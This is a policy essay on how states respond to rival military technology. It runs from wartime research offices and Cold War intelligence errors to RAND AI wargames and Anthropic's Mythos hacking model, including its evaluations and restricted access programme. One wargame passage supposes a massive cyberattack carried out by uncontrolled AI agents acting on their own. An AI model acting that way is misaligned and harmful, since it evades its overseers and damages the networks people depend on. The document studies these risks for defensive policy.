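Day compares three organisations that the United States created to close gaps in military technology. The National Defense Research Committee began in June 1940, after four leaders of American science and industry told President Roosevelt that the armed forces should not decide alone which technologies scientists worked on. Its members kept their jobs and worked for the committee unpaid, one or two days a week. They already knew much of the research under way in universities and companies, and they could start a project without the armed forces' approval.

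The committee was good at starting research, but a gap remained between that research and equipment troops could use. In June 1941 Roosevelt therefore created the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which absorbed the committee and had broader powers. The new office helped solve production problems as well as scientific ones. It developed the DUKW, an amphibious truck, despite resistance from the Army, which gave way after a DUKW rescued men from a stranded Navy vessel during a storm. The committee and the office spent about $500 million during the war, and the government closed them afterwards.

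The United States created the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) in February 1958, after the Soviet satellite Sputnik caused alarm. DARPA looks as far as twenty years ahead and can pursue ideas that the armed forces don't want. It aims to show that a technology is possible, then leaves the Army, Navy or Air Force to develop a usable system and pay for it. Some promising projects stall at this point because nobody has arranged funding for the next stage. When roadside bombs appeared in Iraq, DARPA was in no position to lead the response.

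JIEDDO could do much of what DARPA could not. It bought equipment, trained troops, sent teams to Iraq and Afghanistan to report on new bombs, and helped find the people who made them. Congress let the Pentagon move JIEDDO's money between research, purchasing and staff, which officials considered critical to working quickly. But JIEDDO was set up late and dealt with only one type of threat. It also relied on temporary funding, which made permanent staff harder to recruit.

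The wartime organisation came closest to covering every stage, but it had the president's support, the country was preparing for total war, and companies lent it their best engineers. A peacetime agency could not easily reproduce those conditions. Day also chose three of the more successful American responses, so readers can't tell from the comparison whether failed organisations had the same features.

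Day recommends putting military research and development under a single command, partly to prevent duplication, but the history of GPS is a reason for caution. Budget cuts removed GPS's funding between 1980 and 1982, partly because officials did not see it as a weapon. According to John and Stein, the programme survived because the American system allows competing and parallel efforts. A single commander who shared the sceptics' view might have ended it for good. The DUKW, too, needed a sponsor outside the Army. Some duplication is probably worth funding when nobody knows which idea will work.

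### The costs of haste

Rushing causes problems that may not show up until later. The Pentagon ordered thousands of MRAPs before tests under realistic conditions had begun. The vehicles protected their crews well, but they were too heavy and clumsy for much off-road driving, and some needed design changes after leaving the factory. Buying from several manufacturers increased production but left the armed forces with several designs to maintain. In 2009, with more than 13,000 MRAPs in the field, Sullivan reported that nobody yet understood well what they would cost to keep.

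JIEDDO had similar trouble with its accounts. It hired many contractors before it had a reliable way to track them, and by early 2009 it had spent more than $14 billion. Auditors criticised it for failing to coordinate the work against roadside bombs. The problem extended well beyond JIEDDO. By some estimates, the Pentagon had 20 or more programmes for rapid purchasing or fielding, and each had to learn for itself how to write contracts quickly. Successful programmes also attracted less urgent requests, which eventually slowed them down.

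A hurried response may also be too narrow. John and Stein describe how the United States first added armour to its vehicles, then tried to stop bombs from going off, then bought MRAPs, and only later put enough effort into targeting the networks that made and planted the bombs. Each step made sense under pressure for a quick result. The board thought a broader effort should have started as soon as commanders understood how serious the problem was. The threat fell significantly only in 2007 and 2008, with the help of more troops, better intelligence and local cooperation.

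Slow programmes waste money too. The US military spent more than 13 years and over $7 billion on OCX, a control system for GPS satellites, before the Air Force's head of acquisition recommended in late 2025 that the Pentagon cancel it. In June 2026 GAO warned that slow delivery put the Pentagon's most expensive weapons at high risk of becoming obsolete before they reached the field.

The MRAP succeeded partly because the Pentagon accepted only proven technology and kept its requirements to a minimum. The Pentagon has often not followed this approach in newer programmes. The middle-tier route is supposed to take no more than five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that GAO examined entered it with immature technology between 2018 and 2025. Some of these began at level 3 or 4 on the nine-level readiness scale GAO uses, on which most technologies count as mature at level 7. By contrast, the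 F-15EX fighter entered with mature technology and reached full production within five years. Speeding up production of a known design is therefore much less risky than setting a short deadline for developing new technology.

### Which delays AI could shorten

AI would probably not have saved much time designing the MRAP, because suitable designs already existed. It might have helped with the paperwork by flagging that the tracking entry had not changed for months, drafting the missing analysis and alerting senior officers that the casualty data still supported the request. But several generals had already heard the case for these vehicles, so an alert would have helped only if one of them had acted on it.

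AI could save more time when software or engineering analysis is delaying a countermeasure. Changing how a jammer recognises signals is this kind of work, and so was some of the work on OCX. Faster programming would not have solved all of OCX's problems, though, because developers who misunderstand what users need can still build the wrong software. GAO found in 2019 that the programme was neglecting feedback from its users, which left a growing list of faults.

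Simulation is another promising use of AI. A system could try thousands of designs in a computer model and pick the few worth building, so that engineers need fewer physical prototypes. Many weapon programmes would have to build the models first. GAO reports that few of them have a full "digital twin", a computer model kept up to date with data from the real machine, and that few test a complete digital prototype under simulated operating conditions.

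Physical trials and factory production will be harder to speed up with AI. The later tests of the MRAP armoured vehicle included 12,000 miles of driving per vehicle, along with explosions and simulated lightning. AI might help testers choose which trials to run, but people still have to carry them out. It might also help a factory plan its work, but making more steel and tyres requires more plant and materials. Budgets depend on Congress, and although a better cost estimate may help members decide, it doesn't oblige them to vote sooner.

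The armed forces also face delays in adopting AI. In January 2026 the secretary of defense, Pete Hegseth, signed an AI strategy that described moving too slowly as a greater danger than moving imperfectly. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, reported that the budget did not reflect this urgency. It also reported that OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon allows access to its models only through the cloud, so the military can't build them into weapons or field equipment. An enemy could block access to the models by cutting the connection. In March the Army announced a project to develop AI that works when communications fail, but the project is still at an early stage.

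Legal and political disputes can also interrupt adoption, causing delays that a faster model could not prevent. Anthropic was the first company to put leading AI models on the government's classified networks, and it won a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. Talks later broke down because the company would not drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

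Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official who now works for a security company, told The Cipher Brief that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle is turning a prototype into something people trust in operations. Military AI has to work with missing data and against enemies who try to deceive it, and commanders need to know who is accountable when it makes a mistake. These demands could lengthen testing of a countermeasure that contains AI, even if AI had sped up its design.

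The Cipher Brief goes further and argues that armed forces need years to turn new AI into a battlefield advantage. Its evidence is mainly interviews, and the time needed probably varies a great deal with the use. AI tools already help American forces with intelligence and planning. In Ukraine, where the pressure is much greater, both AI and drones have moved into combat quickly. AI built into a new aircraft or ship takes longer, because it can't be used until the rest of the programme is ready.

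Slow adoption delays attackers too. A rival that has to test its AI, build weapons around it and train troops will take longer to exploit it, unless it can skip some of those stages. John and Stein similarly argued that adversaries in general may accept less testing, lower reliability and more accidents than the Pentagon would.

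## Reacting to a wrong estimate of the rival

A fast response helps only if the defender has judged the rival correctly. A defender that underestimates the rival may do too little or act too late, while one that overestimates it may respond to a threat that is much smaller than it looks or doesn't exist. A government that acts on weak evidence to avoid the first error will make the second more often.

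A simple rule shows what the choice depends on. A defender should prepare before the evidence is complete if

p × L > C + R

where p is the probability that the threat is real, L is the loss that preparing would prevent, C is the cost of preparing, and R is the cost of whatever the rival does in reply. Suppose that p is 20%, L is 100 and C is 10. (The numbers are invented.) The expected benefit is 20, so preparing is worthwhile. But if the preparations lead the rival to build weapons that cost the defender another 15, the total cost is 25, and it would be better to wait. Much of the disagreement about Cold War arms races is really about the size of R.

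### The Soviet bomb came early

American analysts expected the first Soviet atomic bomb in 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. Their estimates had become less accurate over time. According to a later CIA history, its analysts estimated in 1946 that the bomb would come between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947 they doubted that it could come before 1953 and were almost certain that it could not come before 1951. By July 1948 they had settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest possible one. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the test. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) puts the error at five years or more, but the 1948 memo it cites supports a little under four.

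The analysts had little evidence, and much of it was old. Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* quotes a report on a rumoured atomic plant. The report relied partly on one returning witness, who described six brick buildings behind a thirty-foot electrified fence. In the July 1948 memo, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, the CIA told President Truman that lack of progress had seriously disturbed the Soviet leadership in the summer of 1947. That may have been true, but a dictator unhappy with a project can give it more people and materials.

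*JOE-1* (2009) points out that analysts also did not know how deeply Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, so they could not allow for the time espionage had saved. They paid close attention to uranium. In a July 1949 estimate published by the National Security Archive, they put Soviet stocks of uranium oxide at 1,325 to 2,150 tons and expected the mines then in use to run out by 1957. Ore limits how many bombs a country can eventually make but is a poor guide to when the first will be ready. Even the lower figure was several times the roughly 150 tons of uranium that the first Soviet plutonium reactor held.

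The same estimate mentioned evidence that the Soviet Union had completed a plant for extracting plutonium. The analysts suggested that they might have misread it, or that the Soviets had built the plant before they had anything to extract, as the United States had done during the war. In fact, the Soviet Union was already extracting plutonium.

The United States was much better at detecting the first Soviet nuclear test than at predicting it. Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* describes an interim detection network that was operating routinely by the spring of 1949, partly because some officials feared an "atomic Pearl Harbor". An American aircraft collected radioactive debris over the Pacific on 3 September, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. A defender with poor forecasts can therefore still save time by investing in detection.

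### Sputnik and the missile gap

The opposite error followed the launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. According to Lehman's *"Sputnik-like" Events* (2016), experts had expected the launch, and the satellite had no immediate military use. But the US government had told the public that it would launch its own satellite, and had not prepared people for coming second. It had been so confident in the Navy's Vanguard rocket that it ordered a rival Army team to stop work. On 6 December the Vanguard blew up on the launch pad. The United States reached orbit on 31 January 1958 only because the Army had kept its own means of launching a satellite.

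Officials tried to calm the public by pointing out that American nuclear forces were already strong enough. Lehman argues that this made matters worse because it looked like an excuse. Many people now expected a "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union would have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

Sputnik was good evidence that the Soviet Union could build a rocket powerful enough to reach America. It was very weak evidence about how many such rockets the Soviet Union would build. American intelligence had to guess, and its forecasts fell as the evidence improved:

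| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | 100 in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 by mid-1961 |
| August 1960 | By mid-1961, 50 (Army and Navy), 150 (CIA) or 200 (Air Force) |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers in place |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in place |
| Actual number in 1961 | About 4 launchers ready for use |

The 1958 forecast was too high by a factor of about a hundred. Analysts had assumed that the Soviet Union would build roughly as many missiles as it could, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged them by boasting about mass production. But the R-7 missile was too cumbersome to be worth deploying in large numbers. American spy planes had photographed only part of the country, and the first successful spy satellite did not return pictures until August 1960. Self-interest may also have influenced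 the estimates. The August 1960 estimate was split, and the Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles built in response, gave the highest figure.

Meanwhile, the United States expanded its nuclear forces. Three months after Sputnik, the Pentagon decided to speed up the Polaris missile submarine. Engineers cut in two an attack submarine already under construction and inserted a section with 16 missile tubes, so the first patrol took place in 1960 instead of about 1965. In October 1961 the deputy secretary of defense, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that the country had dozens of intercontinental missiles and another 96 missiles on six submarines. By 1967 it had 1,054 intercontinental missiles on land and 656 missiles on submarines. By Lehman's figures, its nuclear stockpile grew from 5,543 weapons in 1957 to 31,255 in 1967.

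Fear of the missile gap cannot explain all of this growth. The stockpile had already grown about eighteenfold between 1950 and 1957, compared with less than sixfold in the ten years after Sputnik. Robert McNamara, the new secretary of defense, told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no missile gap, and the September estimate confirmed that there was none. The Kennedy administration still bought 1,000 Minuteman missiles, though the Air Force had wanted more.

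Some of the response was worth having even though the estimate was wrong. Missile submarines are hard to find, so they gave the United States a more secure second strike, which would have been useful whether the Soviet force was small or large. The government also spent heavily on science education. But the fear also did direct harm. It made flights over Soviet missile fields seem more urgent, and in May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which wrecked a summit meeting on Berlin.

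Overestimating a threat can have far worse consequences than this. In 2002 American intelligence judged that Iraq was continuing its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but the United States found no such programmes after it invaded in 2003. Langan Riekhof and Lin list the evidence the analysts relied on, including Saddam Hussein's earlier use of such weapons and his obstruction of UN inspectors. As with Sputnik, the facts were real but did not support the conclusion.

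### An answer to a defence that barely existed

In the missile gap, the United States reacted to a mistaken forecast. According to the "action-reaction" theory, such mistakes are a normal part of arms races. One side responds to what the other seems likely to build, the other responds in turn, and both end up spending more without becoming safer. McNamara made this argument in a 1967 speech, warning that a large American missile defence would lead the Soviet Union to add missiles, although in the same speech he announced a small defence against China.

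The standard example is the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV), which lets one missile carry several warheads to different targets. CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*, a history from a Washington think tank, traces the work that led to it. In 1961 the Soviet Union had only an experimental missile defence, but American intelligence raised its estimate of what the Soviets might soon deploy, and the president's science advisers worried that American missiles might not reliably get through after 1963. The Air Force sped up its work on penetration aids such as decoys, jammers and chaff. In 1965 the secretary of defense ordered an urgent programme, and an influential Pentagon study called Pen-X concluded that multiple warheads would work well against future defences.

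Engineers had found that decoys and chaff were bulky and hard to release in the right places. Releasing them accurately required a small manoeuvring stage on top of the missile, and that stage could release real warheads just as well. A warhead cost about as much as a good decoy and was much more certain to be useful.

The arithmetic also favoured warheads. If a defence fires the same number of interceptors at every warhead, then

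missiles needed to exhaust the defence = interceptors ÷ (warheads per missile × interceptors fired at each warhead)

The Soviet Union eventually built a defence around Moscow with 64 interceptors. If it fired one at each warhead and never missed, 64 single-warhead missiles would use them all up. With three warheads on each missile, 22 missiles would be enough. If the defenders fired two interceptors at each warhead to be safer, 11 of these missiles would be enough.

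American planners had feared a much larger missile defence than the Moscow system. They suspected that a widespread network of Soviet sites, which they called the Tallinn system, was designed to stop missiles, but it turned out to be a defence against aircraft. By the time the Moscow system was complete, the United States had begun to deploy Minuteman missiles with three warheads each. In 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each side to 200 interceptors. The United States kept its multiple warheads, and the Soviet Union deployed its own a few years later.

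The planners had reason to hurry. Work on a countermeasure that takes five or more years to develop has to begin before the rival's defence is finished, or the defence will go unanswered for years. But starting early means responding to an estimate of the defence, and the finished countermeasure remains even if the estimate proves wrong.

### Rivals or bureaucracies?

Another explanation is that the causes were domestic. Laboratories develop what has become technically possible, armed services want more and better weapons, and politicians don't want to look weak. On this view, the Soviet threat was mainly a justification. MIRV was attractive for reasons unrelated to missile defence. It let the Air Force aim at more targets and gave McNamara a cheaper alternative to buying more missiles.

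The history of penetration aids gives some support to both explanations. Work sped up in 1961 and 1965 as concern about Soviet defences grew, which fits action-reaction fairly well. In 1969 the Air Force postponed an improved chaff dispenser until it saw further signs of Soviet activity, which is hard to explain if it only wanted new equipment. After the Cold War ended, funding collapsed, and the Pentagon closed the main programme in 1997.

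CSIS reports that spending rose after the ABM Treaty, when it should have fallen if the United States had been reacting only to Soviet defences. Part of the reason may be that the treaty could have broken down, and in 1978 a senior Pentagon official, William Perry, told Congress that the Soviet missile defence programme had intensified. Another part was technical momentum, as the Air Force had begun to develop manoeuvrable warheads and then argued that these needed their own decoys.

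The action-reaction theory also does not fit the Soviet build-up well. In the 1960s American officials repeatedly forecast too few Soviet intercontinental missiles, as the strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed in 1974. The Soviet Union had about 1,500 by 1972. If exaggerated fears had driven the American side throughout, the forecasts should have kept being too high.

The Soviet threat seems to best explain why these programmes began, while domestic forces do more to explain their size and why they outlived their original purpose. If so, correcting a wrong estimate is not enough to reverse a response. For example, by late 1961 intelligence estimates no longer showed a missile gap, but the missiles were still on order.

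### Do decoys work?

Analysts still disagree about whether an attacker can cheaply defeat a missile defence. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has long argued that a country able to build long-range missiles could also build simple and effective decoys. CSIS disputes this, citing mostly American experience. The United States took almost a decade to develop reliable chaff and needed elaborate tests with expensive radars. By 1991 a single flight test could cost as much as $100 million.

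The Navy's first penetration aids for Polaris show what happens when the attacker misjudges the defence. They took nearly three years to deliver and could not have defeated the Moscow system. The chaff and jammers worked at the wrong frequencies, and the decoys were too small to show up on the low-frequency Soviet radars. The warheads would also have arrived so close together that the blast from one large Soviet interceptor could have destroyed more than one.

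Soviet engineers had trouble too. In 1961 they tested inflatable decoys, a radar-reducing system and a jammer against their own experimental defence. Its designer, Grigory Kisunko, wrote that operators could tell the decoys from the warhead, that the radar-reducing system failed to open, and that changing the radar pulses overcame the jammer. Kisunko had an obvious interest in this account, and the institute that made the devices recorded that a state commission thought highly of them after further tests.

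More recently, American-built defences in Ukraine have shot down Russian missiles that carried penetration aids. This is evidence that not every decoy works, but only for fairly short-range missiles. Decoys for intercontinental missiles work mainly in space, where there is no air to slow a light balloon more than a heavy warhead. The Ukrainian success also did not last. The Financial Times reported that Ukraine's interception rate against ballistic missiles fell from 37% in August 2025 to 6% in September, apparently because Russia had changed how the missiles manoeuvred near the end of their flight.

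Defenders have an advantage that was rare in earlier wars, because they can change the software that separates warheads from decoys without the attacker knowing. An attacker may therefore have to rely on decoys that stopped working months ago. This uncertainty may help deter an attack, but it offers less reassurance to the people being defended, because the defender also cannot be sure that its software works until an attack.

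### When to reveal a new capability

A rival decides how much of this uncertainty to remove. A secret weapon cannot deter anyone, but once its owner reveals it, the other side can start work on a countermeasure. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that a state is more likely to reveal a capability in peacetime if it has other ways of doing the same job, and if the adversary seems unlikely to respond effectively. Their case study of how the two superpowers hunted each other's missile submarines supports both predictions. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, debate the further risk that the technology will spread.

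*Signals of strength* (Montgomery, 2019) explains that a state may have to demonstrate a weapon, not merely announce it, because military strength is hard to judge from outside and a rival may not believe a claim without proof. Revealing a weapon can also steer the rival's spending to the state's advantage. For example, according to War on the Rocks, the United States made the Soviet Union doubt its existing defences by unveiling the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft.

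In a crisis the reasons are more immediate. A CSIS model, in a report republished by The Republic of Agora (2024), includes three: to put pressure on an opponent without moving forces, to restrain an opponent who likes taking risks, and to make up for setbacks in a smaller conflict elsewhere.

Both Soviet cases support this reasoning. Stalin kept the 1949 test secret because he did not want to give the United States a reason to speed up its own programme, and *JOE-1* suggests that Truman's announcement probably stunned him. Secrecy was sensible against a rival that could respond strongly. Khrushchev faced the same rival but exaggerated his missile force. This gained him some prestige for a few years, but it also helped persuade the United States to build hundreds of missiles when he had about four. Gilpatric's speech in October 1961 then showed that the Americans knew how small the Soviet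 force was.

A state can also stage a demonstration to mislead a rival. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* includes a case study of the Homing Overlay Experiment, a series of American missile-defence tests in the early 1980s. Congressional auditors later found that the Pentagon had planned to set off an explosion in the early tests if the interceptor narrowly missed, so that Soviet observers would think it had hit. The interceptor missed by too much for the plan to be used.

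Concealment therefore gives the defender less warning, and possibly none until the rival first uses the weapon. A public demonstration gives more warning but can make the threat look larger than it is. The defender learns that the rival probably has the weapon, and still has to find out how well it works and how many the rival has.

AI companies have commercial reasons to reveal what governments might prefer to hide. In 2026 the Chinese security company 360 announced Tulongfeng. According to OODA Loop's *China's Mythos Moment*, it is widely regarded as China's answer to Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find software flaws by itself. An announcement like this attracts customers, so it is weak evidence of how good the system is. It also does little to help defenders, because a company or government can advertise its skill at finding flaws while keeping the flaws secret.

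### Exercises about a rival's AI

RAND has been running exercises in which people with government or technical experience respond to sudden advances in AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour format in which 10 to 16 participants play the president's senior national security advisers. They receive news of a crisis, discuss what to do, receive an update, and make a recommendation.

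In a scenario that RAND ran six times, intelligence reports reveal that China has decided to spend $200 billion to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. AGI is roughly AI that can match people at any intellectual task. In the second turn, an American company announces that it has crossed a performance threshold that it says amounts to AGI, and asks for government support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that participants' recommendations depended on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who expected a lasting advantage wanted faster and more aggressive action, even if it bypassed normal government procedures. Those who worried more about the safety of the technology were more willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an agreement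 with China.

The players could not easily check either claim. A Chinese plan to reach AGI in a year is a statement of intent, much like Khrushchev's boasts, and a company seeking public money has a reason to overstate its results.

A second scenario, "Cyber Surprise", is closer to a real jump in capability. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article, describes six sessions that RAND held in 2025. In the scenario, China has developed an AI system called LING MAO that finds and repairs software flaws, and American spies begin to lose their long-standing access to Chinese networks. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American banks, factories and telecommunications, and disrupt Taiwan just before a typhoon. The evidence suggests that China is responsible but doesn't prove it.

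Many participants wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use the remaining access before it disappeared, and some suggested stealing the model. Yet they had no reliable information about what the system could do or how far comparable American models had progressed. This combination is worrying because the fear that waiting would remove the option pushed them to act. In the terms of the rule above, L seemed huge and they had little time to estimate p or R.

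Knowing who is responsible for an attack can matter as much as knowing what they can do. In four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario, players faced a massive cyberattack and favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system acting on its own. In the second turn they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it. A player who had recommended retaliating against China would have targeted the wrong party. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* reports that players in seven other games, in which China exploited American anger about AI, also struggled to identify the source in time to respond.

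These exercises were mostly for experts and former officials. Elected politicians took part in one on 21 July 2026, when members of two House of Representatives committees played the American side in a crisis over Taiwan. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, their opponent was an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The House, in a statement carried by EIN Presswire, described the game as a study of what could happen if China obtained AI as capable as Mythos.

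Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, such as ports, railways and logistics software. A side won a target by placing at least three more tokens on it than its opponent. The American team spread its tokens widely, while the agent concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. The agent then moved on to the commercial software and data that the defenders had left exposed.

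The result depends heavily on the game's rules. Suppose each side has 20 tokens. If the defender places two on each of the ten targets, an attacker who sees this can place five on each of four targets and win all four. A human attacker could do the same, so the game is weak evidence of how much AI adds. But a real defender who doesn't know where the rival's new capability will appear also has to protect many places, while the attacker needs to find only a few weak ones.

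RAND's researchers are cautious about what they can learn from a few runs and plan to do more before judging which policies work best. The participants risked nothing, so they may have been bolder than officials would be in a real crisis. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) uses a newer game, Breakwater, to examine when a country might make the most dangerous choice and attack a competitor's AI programme to slow it down.

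## Giving defenders a head start against new AI capabilities

Defenders have to guess much less when they can use a new capability before attackers have it. AI may give them this head start without anyone planning it, because the companies that spend the most on training tend to reach a capability first and others need time to catch up. In April 2026 Anthropic tried to use that time with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into software. It withheld the model from the public and gave it to organisations whose software many others depend on. The large companies among them disclosed many more flaws without taking longer to fix them. Volunteer projects could not keep up with the reports, and it is too early to tell whether anyone suffered fewer attacks.

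### Why the biggest spenders get there first

The cost of training an AI model to a given standard falls quickly. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. In 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute such falls to two trends. Chips perform more calculations per dollar, and better algorithms need fewer calculations to reach the same performance. They combine the two in a simple model:

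performance = a(h(investment))

Here h converts dollars into calculations and a converts calculations into performance, and both improve over time.

The improvement has an "access effect", which lets more developers afford a given level of performance, and a "performance effect", which gives every developer a better model for the same money. The biggest spenders can therefore reach capabilities that nobody has had before. If a dangerous capability appears only above a certain level of performance, they get it first, followed by companies with moderate budgets and eventually individuals. Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of such a capability and its spread to malicious users the "critical period". During this period, governments can prepare and the leading developers can use their models to build defences.

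Their figures allow a rough estimate of how long the period lasts. Calculations per dollar doubled about every 24 months, and the calculations needed for a given accuracy on ImageNet halved about every nine. Together these trends halve the cost every 6.5 months:

time for the cost to halve = 1 ÷ (1/24 + 1/9) ≈ 6.5 months

follower's delay ≈ 6.5 months × log₂(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget)

A developer with half the leader's budget would be 6.5 months behind, and one with a tenth of it about 22 months. Costs for language models may fall at a different rate. The estimate also assumes that budgets stay constant and that everybody learns of better algorithms at once. But the leaders have raised their spending faster than others and publish less about their methods, which lengthens the delay. There is no delay if a leader publishes its model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone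 run the model on their own computers, or for a thief who steals them.

### When being first does not help

In some fields, an attacker with a weaker model may still beat a defender with a stronger one. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable model of proteins might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a slightly worse one. Doctors would also have to test, make and distribute the cure, so a head start of several months could be far too short. Pilz and colleagues therefore advise governments to prepare ways to restrict the spread of such capabilities.

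The defender's advantage also shrinks when models have little room left to improve. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a larger budget no longer produces a noticeably better one. A leader can still run more copies of its model than anyone else, but the model is no better than its rivals'. This might not be bad for defenders in software security. If a model finds nearly every flaw in a program and the developer fixes them all, an attacker with an equally good model has little left to exploit. This is consistent with Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument that heavy investment by both sides can eventually favour the defender, but it depends on developers fixing the flaws they find.

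A well-funded government may start only slightly behind the leader. Even a large technical advantage helps defenders only if someone uses it to build defences. The company with the best model may have no commercial reason to build them, and an automated defence may need legal permission to enter sensitive networks or to act without human approval.

### What Mythos could do

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the model's hacking skill to general improvements in coding and reasoning. Mythos had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. It had also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

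The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level exercises in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete any of these before April 2025. AISI also tested Mythos on a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

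A month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the newer version finished the same attack in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, which the earlier version had failed to finish, in three of ten.

These simulated networks had no defenders watching them, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended company.

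The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also a government body, compared Mythos with later models. Its ExploitBench test gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs from web pages, along with the fixes, and measures how far the model gets towards a full attack. CTF-Archive consists of difficult exercises in finding hidden text. These are the scores, in per cent, from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026):

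| Model | Developer | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 57.2 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | 21.4 | 39.3 |

Mythos was far ahead at building attacks, but GPT-5.5 did slightly better on the other test, and OpenAI released it only 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. So Anthropic's lead over its closest competitor was short, at least on some skills. (CAISI switched off the companies' outer safeguards for these tests. The public version of GPT-5.5 restricts dangerous uses.)

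AISI considers the two models' gains in hacking ability among the largest since it began testing in 2023. In November 2025 it estimated that this ability was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that both models substantially exceeded the faster trend, and that it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

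### Who got access

Anthropic called its programme Project Glasswing. The 12 launch partners, counting Anthropic itself, included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also received the model, and some partners had been using it for several weeks before the announcement. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. (Open-source software is software whose code anyone can read and reuse, and volunteers maintain much of it.)

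IBM joined in May, and on 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. In October it moved existing members into a broader programme with three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply.

### Did it make software safer?

The most thorough study so far is by Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, who compared 13 companies and organisations in Glasswing with 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic's terms barred the Chinese firms from all its models, so none of them could join later and blur the comparison. Mosk counted the software flaws that each firm disclosed from October 2025 to September 2026 and calculated

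effect of access = change at Glasswing firms − change at Chinese firms

using logarithms, so that the result is a proportional change. The estimate was 0.784, and e^0.784 is about 2.2, so Glasswing firms disclosed about 120% more flaws than they would have if they had followed the Chinese trend. That is about 36 more per firm each month, on top of an earlier average of 29. Disclosures of flaws that could do the most damage rose by about 150%.

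Including Russian firms, which Anthropic also excludes, gave almost the same figure. But this adds very little, because the nine firms had only ten disclosed flaws between them in that period.

The size of the effect depends on the comparison. Relative to 26 large firms outside China, disclosures at Glasswing firms rose by only about 40%. This comparison ends in May, before the other firms might have gained access to Mythos, so it leaves out the months with the biggest increases. The 26 firms could also use strong public models from American companies, while the Chinese firms could not use at least Anthropic's. The 120% figure therefore probably overstates what Mythos would add for a Western firm that already uses the best public models.

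Mythos may not explain all of the rise either. The average Glasswing firm's own security team went from about 4 published finds a month to 32, which is hard to explain without the model. But that was only a third, or perhaps two-fifths, of the total increase. Reports from outside researchers, who had no access to Mythos, roughly tripled.

Firms did not take longer to fix flaws. Mosk measured the time from report to fix using reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers and passes them to the software's maker. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributors, which package open-source software for users, also passed on fixes for Glasswing firms' flaws as quickly as before, usually within a day.

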